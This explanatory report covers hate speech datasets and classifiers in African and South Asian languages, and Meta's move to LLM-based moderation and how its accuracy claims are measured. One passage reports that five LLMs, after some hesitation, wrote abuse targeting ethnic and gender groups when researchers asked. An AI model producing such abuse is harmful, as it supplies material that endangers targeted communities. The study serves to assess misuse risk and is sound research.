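Some researchers have tried to use the differences between annotators. Röttger and colleagues describe one such method, "jury learning", in which a model predicts how a group of people with chosen characteristics would judge a post. A platform could specify a jury of six Kelsh and six Dovari, but it would still need a policy for six-to-six splits, which can't be derived from the data.

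### AfriHate

The largest effort to collect such data in African languages is AfriHate. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AFRIHATE*, describe it as a response to the lack of local data and local involvement in moderation. The dataset contains 90,437 tweets in 15 languages, posted between 2012 and 2023. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive (or offensive) or neutral. For hateful tweets, they also recorded whether the target was ethnicity, politics, religion, gender, disability or something else.

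The tweets were difficult to find because Twitter's search interface recognised only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, and existing software often misidentified the others, especially when users mixed languages or scripts. The researchers therefore trained their own language identification model. They searched by keyword, hashtag, location and account name, and asked native speakers for local insults. They also had social media influencers invite followers to suggest words through an anonymous form.

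Keyword searches often returned harmless tweets. The Hausa word *aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight languages, native speakers therefore first picked out tweets that seemed likely to be hateful or abusive. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from public figures who often posted hate or abuse. Collecting from such figures finds examples quickly, but a few authors may again dominate the data.

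The usual crowdsourcing sites had too few speakers of these languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained three to 11 annotators for each. Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. The table covers the 13 languages from south of the Sahara. Agreement is measured by Randolph's kappa. The last two columns give F1 scores out of 100 for the hateful category alone, first for a multilingual transformer fine-tuned on AfriHate, then for GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples in its prompt.

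| Language | Agreement | Share hateful | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.63 | 45.3% | 78 | 68 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 5.2% | 73 | 41 |
| Igbo | 0.80 | 5.0% | 91 | 75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | 26.8% | 79 | 82 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 11.1% | 49 | 57 |
| Oromo | 0.63 | 45.6% | 80 | 73 |
| Somali | 0.46 | 8.3% | 33 | 45 |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 18.8% | 88 | 80 |
| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 58.0% | 85 | 64 |
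| Twi | 0.75 | 11.4% | 60 | 54 |
| Xhosa | 0.62 | 5.7% | 72 | 38 |
| Yoruba | 0.68 | 3.1% | 12 | 53 |
| Zulu | 0.81 | 3.4% | 80 | 68 |

The agreement figures are not comparable with Ayele's, which use stricter versions of kappa, and are not fully comparable with each other. Muhammad and colleagues think agreement was high in Kinyarwanda, Twi, Hausa and Zulu partly because people had already selected the tweets. Agreement was lowest in Somali and Tigrinya, which had no such step.

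The share of hateful tweets in the dataset reflects how the researchers searched for tweets. It doesn't show that 58% of all tweets in Tigrinya are hateful, or that Tigrinya speakers are more hateful than Yoruba speakers. The share also affects the F1 scores. A program that labelled every Tigrinya tweet in the dataset as hateful would have a precision of 58% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 73, which is higher than GPT-4o's 64.

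Across all 15 languages and all three categories, the fine-tuned model had an average F1 of 78. GPT-4o averaged about 62 with no examples and 71 with 20. The fine-tuned model was usually better, but it needed enough hateful tweets to learn from. GPT-4o did much better in Yoruba, where the data contained only 150 hateful tweets. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer LLMs may have narrowed the gap in the other languages.

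Of the 2,246 hateful tweets in Amharic, 1,247 had a political target and 902 an ethnic one, and some had more than one target. Political and ethnic targets are hard to separate in Ethiopia, where many parties represent ethnic groups. A platform whose rules protect ethnicity but not political affiliation would have to relabel many of these tweets before using them.

Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is high. They want native or near-native speakers to review the results.

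### Slurs and references that change

Annotators label posts according to what the words mean at the time. Since Ethiopia's change of government in 2018, people have invented new insults and given existing words new meanings. Ayele lists *yeqen jib*, a kind of hyena, and "junta", both used for Tigrayans. *Jawusa* became a term for young Amharas. A classifier trained on tweets from 2017 would have had few or no examples of these uses to learn from, and a keyword search from that year would not have included them.

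Allusions can be even harder to follow. One tweet in the crowdsourced data said that scattered flour had come back as a storm. People used the phrase in July 2021, when the TPLF captured North Wollo after the government had announced the group's complete destruction. An annotator who did not know this might think the tweet was about the weather.

Training posts can stay in use for years. The English posts in Dencker and colleagues' 2026 dataset date from 2008 to 2019. AfriHate ends in 2023, when Twitter stopped giving researchers free access. If the test posts are as old as the training posts, a classifier's score will stay the same while its performance on current posts gets worse. Researchers would need to label recent posts to notice the decline.

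### The effect on annotators

Labelling hate speech can be distressing, and in a divided society annotators may have to read abuse of their own group or posts about killings near their homes. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge the effect on annotators' well-being. They paid annotators more than the minimum wage and let them contact the research team or stop at any time.

Letting annotators stop protects them but can also affect the data. If the people the posts attack find the work hardest and leave first, the remaining annotators will increasingly come from other groups. Researchers could detect this by recording who leaves and comparing their labels with those of the people who stay.

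## How well do classifiers work in the languages of divided societies?

Classifiers are much less reliable on ordinary posts than on the test sets researchers usually build. On random tweets from Nigeria, Kenya and India, none of the public tools researchers tested was accurate enough to remove hate speech without human review. In Ethiopia, the best of three tools missed about a third of the hate speech in Amharic and most of it in Afaan Oromo. Classifiers are more useful for choosing which posts people should read first. Most of these results come from old models, and platforms' internal systems may do better.

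### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) labelled a random sample of Nigerian tweets instead of relying only on keyword searches. They started with 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin. The four annotators came from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and three of them labelled each tweet.

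Of about 30,000 random tweets, 49 (0.16%) were hateful. Another 1.6% were offensive, which here means they insulted someone without attacking a group.

To train classifiers, the researchers labelled another 4,012 tweets that were more likely to be hateful. They found some by searching for 89 terms associated with hate and 45 names of groups. For the rest they used 25 rounds of active learning, in which a classifier picks out tweets it scores as probably hateful, people label some of them, and the researchers retrain the classifier on the results. The keyword search would have missed about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample. Classifiers trained on the active learning tweets also did better on random tweets than those trained on the same number of tweets from the keyword search.

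The researchers scored classifiers by average precision, which measures how close to the top of a ranked list a classifier puts the hateful posts. Suppose it ranks ten posts, and the two hateful ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first hateful post and 2 out of 4 at the second, so average precision is (1.00 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or 75%. The table compares scores on random tweets with scores on a test set in which half the tweets were hateful.

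| Classifier | Half hateful | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets and fine-tuned on NaijaHate | 89% | 34% |
| Perspective | 60% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 60% | 3% |
| XLM-T, fine-tuned on American posts | 52% | 0.6% |

The American training data caused some odd mistakes. A Hausa phrase for "How are you?" contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews, and XLM-T gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores.

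Part of the drop in every row occurs because hateful tweets are much rarer in the second set. A random ranking would score about 50% on the first set and 0.16% on the second, so NaijaXLM-T's 34% is roughly 200 times better than chance. That was still not good enough for automatic removal, because no threshold gave NaijaXLM-T both precision and recall above 50%, and its best F1 was 0.40. These figures are also uncertain, because there were only 49 hateful tweets and each tweet changes recall by about two percentage points.

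### One day of Twitter

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took random tweets from 21 September 2022 for *HateDay*. They labelled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The table gives the best average precision for each country, first on existing research datasets and then on the random tweets.

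| Country | Share hateful | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 62% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 66% | 31% |
| United States | 0.5% | 59% | 12% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 32% | 9% |

The classifier trained on NaijaHate was best for Nigeria, and Perspective was best for the other three. Across languages, the best scores on random tweets ranged from 7% for Turkish to 38% for French. Arabic and Indonesian scored about 10% and 11%, and English scored about the same despite its abundant training data.

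Tonneau and colleagues suggest that performance depends more on whether the training data covers the groups that people attack in a given place. Classifiers did better where the targets in research datasets resembled the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled posts made no significant difference. In India, 41% of the hate was about religion, mostly against Muslims, and researchers have studied that kind of hate more than political hate. This explanation is promising but not established, because there were only 12 samples. India's higher share of hateful tweets would also raise its average precision even if the classifier were no better.

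Many of the false positives were offensive tweets that did not attack a group. Others quoted hateful remarks or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, expanded the data to 540,000 tweets and labelled them according to Twitter's own policy. The best average precision was 28% for India, 10% for Kenya and 5% for Nigeria. The NaijaHate classifier, which had reached 31% on the earlier Nigerian sample, did no better than Perspective. The change in definition may explain much of this. HateDay's annotators counted attacks on political groups as hate, and their guidelines partly followed those behind NaijaHate. Twitter's policy covered characteristics such as ethnicity and religion but not politics. A classifier can therefore seem to fail because the platform defines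 hate differently from its training data.

The team also tested GPT-5.1, a newer LLM from OpenAI. It caught most of the hate but flagged far too many harmless tweets. This may be partly because the team instructed it to count even "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement. The model also had to answer with a single digit. A prompt that matched the annotators' rules might have produced fewer false alarms.

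### What human review would cost

If people check what a classifier flags, a false alarm takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time but doesn't remove anyone's post. In Nigeria, reviewers would have to read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets to catch 60% of the hateful ones. Nigerians posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so reviewers would read 9,200 a day and find roughly 880 hateful ones, or about one in ten. At 100 tweets an hour, this would take 12 people working eight hours a day.

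The amount of reading rises steeply as reviewers try to catch more hate. To catch 76% of it, they would have to read 92,000 tweets a day, and the additional 82,800 would include only about 235 hateful ones. HateDay similarly finds that in most places, catching more than 80% of the hate would mean reading at least 10% of all tweets. For Kenya, that is 19,300 tweets a day, of which about one in 80 would be hateful.

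Platforms can reduce the work by putting popular posts first. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue that ranked tweets by this formula:

priority = hate score × log(1 + likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes)

Moderators can prevent much of the engagement with hate by checking relatively few tweets, because about 11% of the hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement. Preventing 80% of that engagement across the eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators if three people checked each tweet, at a cost of 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one person checking each tweet, it would take 7,200 moderators and 2.6% of revenue. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, the simulated system prevented about a quarter of the engagement on average, and almost none in Arabic.

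The estimates assume that reviewers act quickly and decide correctly. They also omit most languages of divided societies, because the team chose only widely used languages that already had a public hate speech dataset.

The formula also gives a priority of zero to any tweet with no early engagement, however hateful it is, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement. Giving them no priority is sensible if the aim is to reduce how much hate people see, but a threat that only a few neighbours have read can still be dangerous.

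Twitter left most of the hateful tweets up. When the researchers checked after five months, only about 20% were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. One that remained called Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, a cockroach, insulted him for being a Tutsi and threatened his soldiers with death.

### An audit of Ethiopian posts

Neither NaijaHate nor HateDay included an Ethiopian language. In *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) tested three public classifiers on posts in Amharic and Afaan Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. Chala chose 951 posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, written between 2020 and 2025 by political activists, influencers and ordinary users. Many concerned the war in Tigray, later fighting in Amhara and Oromia, or the 2020 assassination of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa.

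Two people labelled every post as hate, counterspeech (which answers or challenges hate) or neutral. After resolving disagreements and dropping posts that did not fit, Chala had 838 posts, 597 of them hateful. The labellers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.97, far higher than in the Amharic projects that Ayele describes. The posts may have been unusually clear, in which case the classifiers would do worse on typical ones.

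Perspective supports neither language and rejected every post, so Chala also ran it on human translations into English. The second classifier was AfroXLMR, a multilingual transformer adapted to African languages, which Chala fine-tuned on the Amharic tweets in AfriHate. The third, Amharic mBERT, was built only for Amharic.

| Classifier | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
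| Perspective, on English translations | Amharic | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Perspective, on English translations | Afaan Oromo | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR | Afaan Oromo | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Perspective's figures cover only the 687 translations it could score. Its recall was poor even in English, which suggests that translation removes some of what makes a post hateful, or that Perspective does not detect translated Ethiopian insults. Amharic mBERT's F1 was 24 points lower on Chala's posts than the 0.92 reported on its own test data.

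AfroXLMR detected only 45 of the 266 hateful posts in Afaan Oromo. AfriHate includes Oromo tweets, although Chala writes that it has none and attributes the result to a lack of training data. A model trained on those tweets reached an F1 of 80 out of 100 for hate on AfriHate's own test set. The audit therefore shows how poorly a model trained on Amharic hate speech detects hate in Afaan Oromo. This is not surprising, because the two languages use different scripts and belong to different branches of their language family. A model trained on Oromo posts might do much better, although it would probably also lose accuracy outside its own test set.

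All three tools are public, so the audit cannot show how well Facebook, X or TikTok detect hate in these languages. The platforms have their own classifiers and can also use reports from users and an account's history. Chala found that the companies' public documents do not give error rates for Ethiopian languages, so outsiders have little other evidence of how well the platforms detect hate in them.

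### Is over-removal rare?

Chala concludes that the classifiers mainly miss hate and that false positives are comparatively rare. Good evidence supports the first claim, but precision was high largely because 71% of the posts were hateful, which left few harmless ones to flag by mistake. Of the 139 Amharic posts that were not hateful, AfroXLMR flagged 20 (14%) and mBERT flagged 29 (21%).

If AfroXLMR had the same error rates on 10,000 Amharic posts of which 1% were hateful, it would correctly flag 64 posts and wrongly flag about 1,420. Precision would be about 4%, not 91%, and a platform that removed everything it flagged would delete 22 harmless posts for every hateful one.

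The real figure is probably higher than that, because the harmless posts in the audit were harder to classify than ordinary ones. They came from political arguments, and some were counterspeech that may have repeated the hateful words. A classifier should make fewer mistakes on posts about football or the weather. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary posts, precision would be 39%. The audit cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, but a test on a random sample of Amharic posts could.

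Most of the false positives were counterspeech, meaning posts that opposed hate. In Amharic, counterspeech made up 17 of AfroXLMR's 20 false positives and 20 of mBERT's 29. Chala reports that mBERT flagged counterspeech almost as often as it flagged hate.

### Volunteers and mass reporting

Between November 2025 and June 2026, Chala also interviewed 20 people who respond to hate and false claims in Ethiopia. Twelve were mainly fact-checkers, four wrote or filmed counterspeech, and four did both. Chala deliberately included people on opposing political sides, found many of the interviewees through other participants, and gave all 20 pseudonyms.

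Much of the participants' work is what users might expect a platform to do. Senait, who organises a fact-checking campaign, translates the platforms' rules into Amharic and Afaan Oromo and shows people how to report posts. Most participants are unpaid volunteers, and those who depend on grants or other jobs described their funding as unstable. Senait said she had lost sleep and peace of mind because of the work.

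Chala's participants use AI to translate, summarise and sort material, but do not trust it to decide what a post means. One showed Chala an Afaan Oromo post that Facebook had translated so badly that an English reader could not tell whether it attacked a group, defended it or reported on it.

Some participants said platforms had penalised them for counterspeech. Henok, who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok, said the system detects "the sensitive words but not the purpose of the post". Others had learned to paraphrase hateful remarks instead of quoting them. Paraphrasing may keep their posts online, but it makes it harder to show readers exactly what someone said.

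Rival groups also use reporting against each other. Participants described posts that were doing well and then suddenly attracted many reports. Getachew, who works for a civil society organisation, said that people use the rules "as weapons in political conflict". A platform that treated the number of reports as evidence of hate would give the better-organised side the power to remove its opponents' posts.

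Chala argues that platforms do not distinguish these campaigns from honest reports, and that they use both to improve their systems. The interviews are good evidence that mass reporting happens and that volunteers believe it works. But participants could not see how a platform had weighed the reports, so they could not know whether a removal was due to the reports, a classifier or a human reviewer.

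### LLMs in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, tested GPT-4o and several open models: DeepSeek-7B and versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. For each language, they used 500 hateful and 500 harmless comments from TikTok and YouTube. The prompt defined hate speech and gave six labelled examples.

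| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o recall | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afaan Oromo | 51% | 8% | 49% | 90% |
| Amharic | 50% | 21% | 51% | 100% |
| Tigrinya | 47% | 32% | 50% | 96% |
| English mixed with an Ethiopian language | 54% | 15% | 57% | 93% |
| English only | 88% | 86% | 68% | 100% |

GPT-4o and Mistral-7B could not tell hateful posts from harmless ones in the Ethiopian languages, where their accuracy was close to the roughly 50% that guessing would give. GPT-4o labelled most posts harmless. Mistral-7B had the best F1 in all three languages, but only because it flagged nearly everything. In Amharic, it flagged 986 of the 1,000 posts and had an F1 of 67.

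No other model did much better, and the models may not have been the only problem. On AfriHate, GPT-4o had an F1 of 68 for hate in Amharic, compared with 30 here. Differences in the prompts and posts could explain some of this gap, but unreliable labels could also pull every model towards 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure annotator agreement on these posts. In earlier work with the same annotators, kappa for Amharic was only 0.39, although they had to agree on the target and type of abuse as well as on whether a post was hateful.

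The published results also seem to contain a copying error. DeepSeek-7B and a larger Llama model have identical scores in Tigrinya and in English, and their scores for Amharic and Afaan Oromo appear to be swapped.

The researchers also asked five models to write abuse aimed at people with particular ethnic and gender identities. All five did so, although GPT-4o and Llama 3 hesitated at first. The prompts and published examples were in English, and native English speakers judged the results. This suggests that the models could produce plausible abuse of Ethiopians in English, but it does not show how well they could write it in Amharic or Tigrinya, or how often they would refuse.

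*AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, a later article on Ethiopia's AI policy by Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026), recommends that the government do more to include local languages and prevent misuse of AI. A model that detects hate poorly in a language but writes it well could help people who spread hate more than the moderators trying to stop them. The evidence so far that a model can combine the two in one language is incomplete, because the team tested detection and generation mainly in different languages.

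### Tigrinya in two scripts

Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) report much better results for Tigrinya in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*. They collected comments from popular YouTube channels, and nine native speakers labelled 13,717 of them. Tigrinya has its own script, Ge'ez, but about 64% of the comments collected contained Tigrinya in Latin letters. There is no standard spelling in Latin letters, so people write the same word differently. A classifier trained only on Ge'ez text would not have learned the Latin spellings found in most of these comments.

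The team included both scripts. To avoid relying on a short list of insults, it used a word embedding to expand a few starting words, some of them harmless, into 8,728 related terms. It chose 15,000 comments containing those terms, added 5,000 random ones, and had annotators label as many as they could.

Small models that learned to recognise abuse, sentiment and topic together performed best, with an accuracy of up to 86%. This was seven points higher than the large commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. At least one of those two must therefore have scored about 79%, which suggests that LLMs of that period could understand at least some Tigrinya.

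The benchmark measures abuse, including insults unrelated to ethnicity or religion, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for hate speech. Half the test comments were abusive. If only 5% were abusive, and the best model were equally accurate on abusive and harmless comments, about 24% of the comments it flagged would be abusive.

None of these studies tested a model from the second half of 2026. General-purpose models have improved quickly, and the best current ones may not fail as GPT-4o did in Amharic, or even as GPT-5.1 did on Twitter. To find out, researchers would need to give current models a local policy and test them on random posts in these languages.

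### Communal violence in Bengali

Incitement to communal violence is even harder for a classifier to detect than hate in general, because there are fewer examples of it. *Mapping Violence* (Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of about 13,000 Bengali comments for this purpose. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context* (Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues, 2025) used it to train BanglaBERT, a transformer for Bengali.

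About 35% of the comments were violent, but two-thirds of those were unrelated to communal conflict. That left roughly 1,200 comments about religious groups, 200 about ethnic groups and 60 about differences of language or region. BanglaBERT reached a macro F1 of 0.60.

The researchers tried to generate more examples. One method turned a sentence about the police being afraid to shoot people into "Doing this, doing this, it becomes." Paraphrasing software worked better, and the team also added examples by hand. Adding 1,794 comments and combining several models raised macro F1 only to 0.63.

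Khondoker and colleagues found that the models sometimes misunderstood the context but were still highly confident in their answers. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would leave these mistakes unchecked. The language can also be ambiguous, as in the comment "May Goddess Durga destroy these demons." Durga kills a demon in Hindu myth, so this could be an ordinary festival prayer or a wish for violence against people the writer regards as demons.

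During the Durga Puja festival in 2021, an image that appeared to show a Quran in a Hindu temple spread on social media in Bangladesh. At least 150 people were injured in the violence that followed, and attackers targeted 80 temples. The researchers use this post to explain why the problem matters. Even a perfect text classifier would have missed it, because it could have processed the comments under the image but not the image itself.

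## What happens when platforms automate moderation in conflict-prone countries?

Automation lets a platform check far more posts, in more languages, than people could read. It also repeats a mistake on every similar post, and those mistakes can fall mainly on one side of a conflict. This happened in Israel and Palestine in 2021, when Meta removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta reports that its newest systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. However, its published results are worldwide averages or cover other problems, such as scams, so they do not show how well the systems handle hate speech in Ethiopia or Myanmar.

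### Waiting for someone to report hate

Until January 2025, Meta used software to look for hate speech without waiting for complaints. It then limited these searches mainly to illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and now relies more on user reports for less severe violations. The cutback affected enforcement of the rules on hateful conduct, bullying, and violence and incitement, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

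Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. To reduce over-enforcement, Meta switched off some of its software, raised the threshold for removal and sometimes required more than one layer of review. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

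Social Media Today points out that a company that removes much less content will make fewer wrongful removals, even if its decisions are no more accurate. If 15% of removals are wrong, for example, cutting removals from 1,000 to 500 reduces the mistakes from 150 to 75.

Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last three months of 2024. In early 2025 it removed 3.4 million, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the third quarter the figure was 1.2 million, 79% below the level before the change. An Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation. "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," he replied, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.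 Meta had also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, so part of the fall may come from posts that it now allows.

Relying on user reports works only if people report hate and the platform acts on it. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram through the ordinary reporting system. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). The ADL chose the material, and Meta might dispute that all of it broke the rules. In another study, flagging seems to have made almost no difference. About 19% of flagged antisemitic posts disappeared, compared with 18% of unflagged ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*.

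In a divided society, user reports may miss dangerous posts. Most people who see the petrol post follow a Kelsh shopkeeper, and those who believe the story have no reason to report it. The Dovari families the post endangers may never see it. Rival groups can also organise reports against each other's harmless posts, as volunteers in Ethiopia described.

In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025), the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and noted that the company had published nothing about whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights.

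### Replacing human reviewers with LLMs

After changing which posts it examines in 2025, Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also change how it examines them. Meta (2026) plans to introduce more advanced AI systems over several years, each only once it consistently outperforms current methods. The company says these systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and adapt quickly to new slang and code words. People will still write the rules and make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

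By June 2026, LLMs had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives this figure as a share of staff, which does not follow from a share of tasks in some areas. Contractors were the first to lose work.

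The start date of the replacement is less clear. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the replacement to 2025, before the announcement. That may be partly right, because in early 2025 Meta was already using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. Some of the "replaced" reviews may therefore be complaints that software closed without a person reading the post.

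The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Fasching and Lelkes found that different models can give very different scores to the same sentence, so test results for one model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

### What Meta's accuracy claims leave out

Meta claims that LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100, then on the simplest reading of the claim, LLMs would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%. This would be a useful improvement, but both of Meta's percentages are averages. The invented figures below show how a system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall and still be much worse in less common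 languages.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 950 | 770 |
| Other languages | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives separate results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for hate speech. The new systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's example of detecting nuance is a fake sports shop that used a real logo with suspiciously low prices. Detecting such a shop is a different skill from knowing that "spots" was once a threat in Kenya.

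Before Meta uses an automated system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This test is sensible where such reviewers exist, but in a language with few reviewers, there may be few reliable decisions to compare against.

The 98% figure also describes coverage, not accuracy. If 6 billion people are online, the remaining 2% is 120 million people. Speakers of small languages in poor countries are also less likely to be online, so a percentage of internet users underrepresents them.

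Some Meta employees are much less positive. They told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account, in which some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and one employee tried to contact teams that no longer existed. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its figures of 13% and 10%.

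The employees gave no error rates, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the new systems harshly. But their account does not contradict Meta's figures, because a system can be more accurate than people on average and still be less accurate than they are in Amharic.

Meta could settle much of this by publishing test results for each language. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's co-chairs ask the company to share results showing how its models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

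### Did abuse increase after January 2025?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to classify the comments, and compared the six months before Meta's change with the six months after.

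The group published the results in June 2026 and reported that violent threats and hate had quadrupled. But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing CCDH's counts by these totals gives a less dramatic result:

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
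|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The shares of threats and hate rose by about two-thirds, while the share of bullying did not change. The politicians still received over three times as much abuse, and that amount matters to them regardless of the share.

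The cause is harder to establish. Meta had also begun recommending more political posts, and Donald Trump returned to office that January. Either could have brought angrier people into the comments. A comparison with a platform that had not changed its enforcement would have helped identify the cause. Human reviewers found the models' results about 79% accurate, but the errors would not produce an increase unless they became more common after January.

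Meta said that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not address the report's claims because it had not seen the report before publication, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). But according to Ynetnews, *WIRED* reported that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance. Many of the highlighted comments reportedly disappeared shortly before the report was published. Good also rejected claims that the policy changes had led to more antisemitic content.

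CCDH and Meta could both be right. Comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook, so abuse of those politicians could rise sharply without noticeably changing a worldwide average. For the same reason, Meta's average is weak evidence that hate did not increase in a small country at risk of violence. CCDH's results do not show an increase there either, because they concern American politicians.

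### Why proactive rates do not show how much hate is missed

For years Meta answered critics by citing its proactive rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this rate as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. The rate excludes violating posts that Meta missed.

Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Software finds 95 of them, and reviewers remove another five after complaints. The proactive rate is 95%, although 900 posts are still up. If the platform ignored the complaints, the rate would rise to 100%, even though five more posts would stay up. A removal also counts as proactive if thousands of people saw the post before the software found it, provided nobody had reported it.

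In early 2021, Facebook was reporting a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed, its researchers estimated at the time that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech and about 0.6% of views of violence and incitement. Facebook told the *Wall Street Journal* that these figures left out other measures, such as showing a post to fewer people. The figures are over five years old and don't measure the current systems, but they show that a system can have a high proactive rate and very low recall.

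Removal counts are ambiguous too. They could fall because people post less hate, the company looks for less of it, or the company has changed its rules.

In late 2025 Meta began publishing a more useful figure, "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the averages were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These are worldwide averages for removals under all of Meta's rules, so precision for Oromo hate speech could be far lower without visibly changing them. The figures also don't measure how much violating content Meta missed.

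Meta adds that it removes less than 0.1% of all content by mistake, which could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Meta also reports that a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025, producing mistakes far faster than a human reviewer who misunderstood a rule could have.

Prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content, comes closest to measuring what the company misses. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of what people see, but a worldwide figure can hide a surge in one country. Suppose a massacre takes place in a country with 1% of Facebook's views, and hate speech there rises from 0.02% of views to 0.2%. The worldwide figure would rise only from 0.02% to 0.022%, and rounding would probably hide the change.

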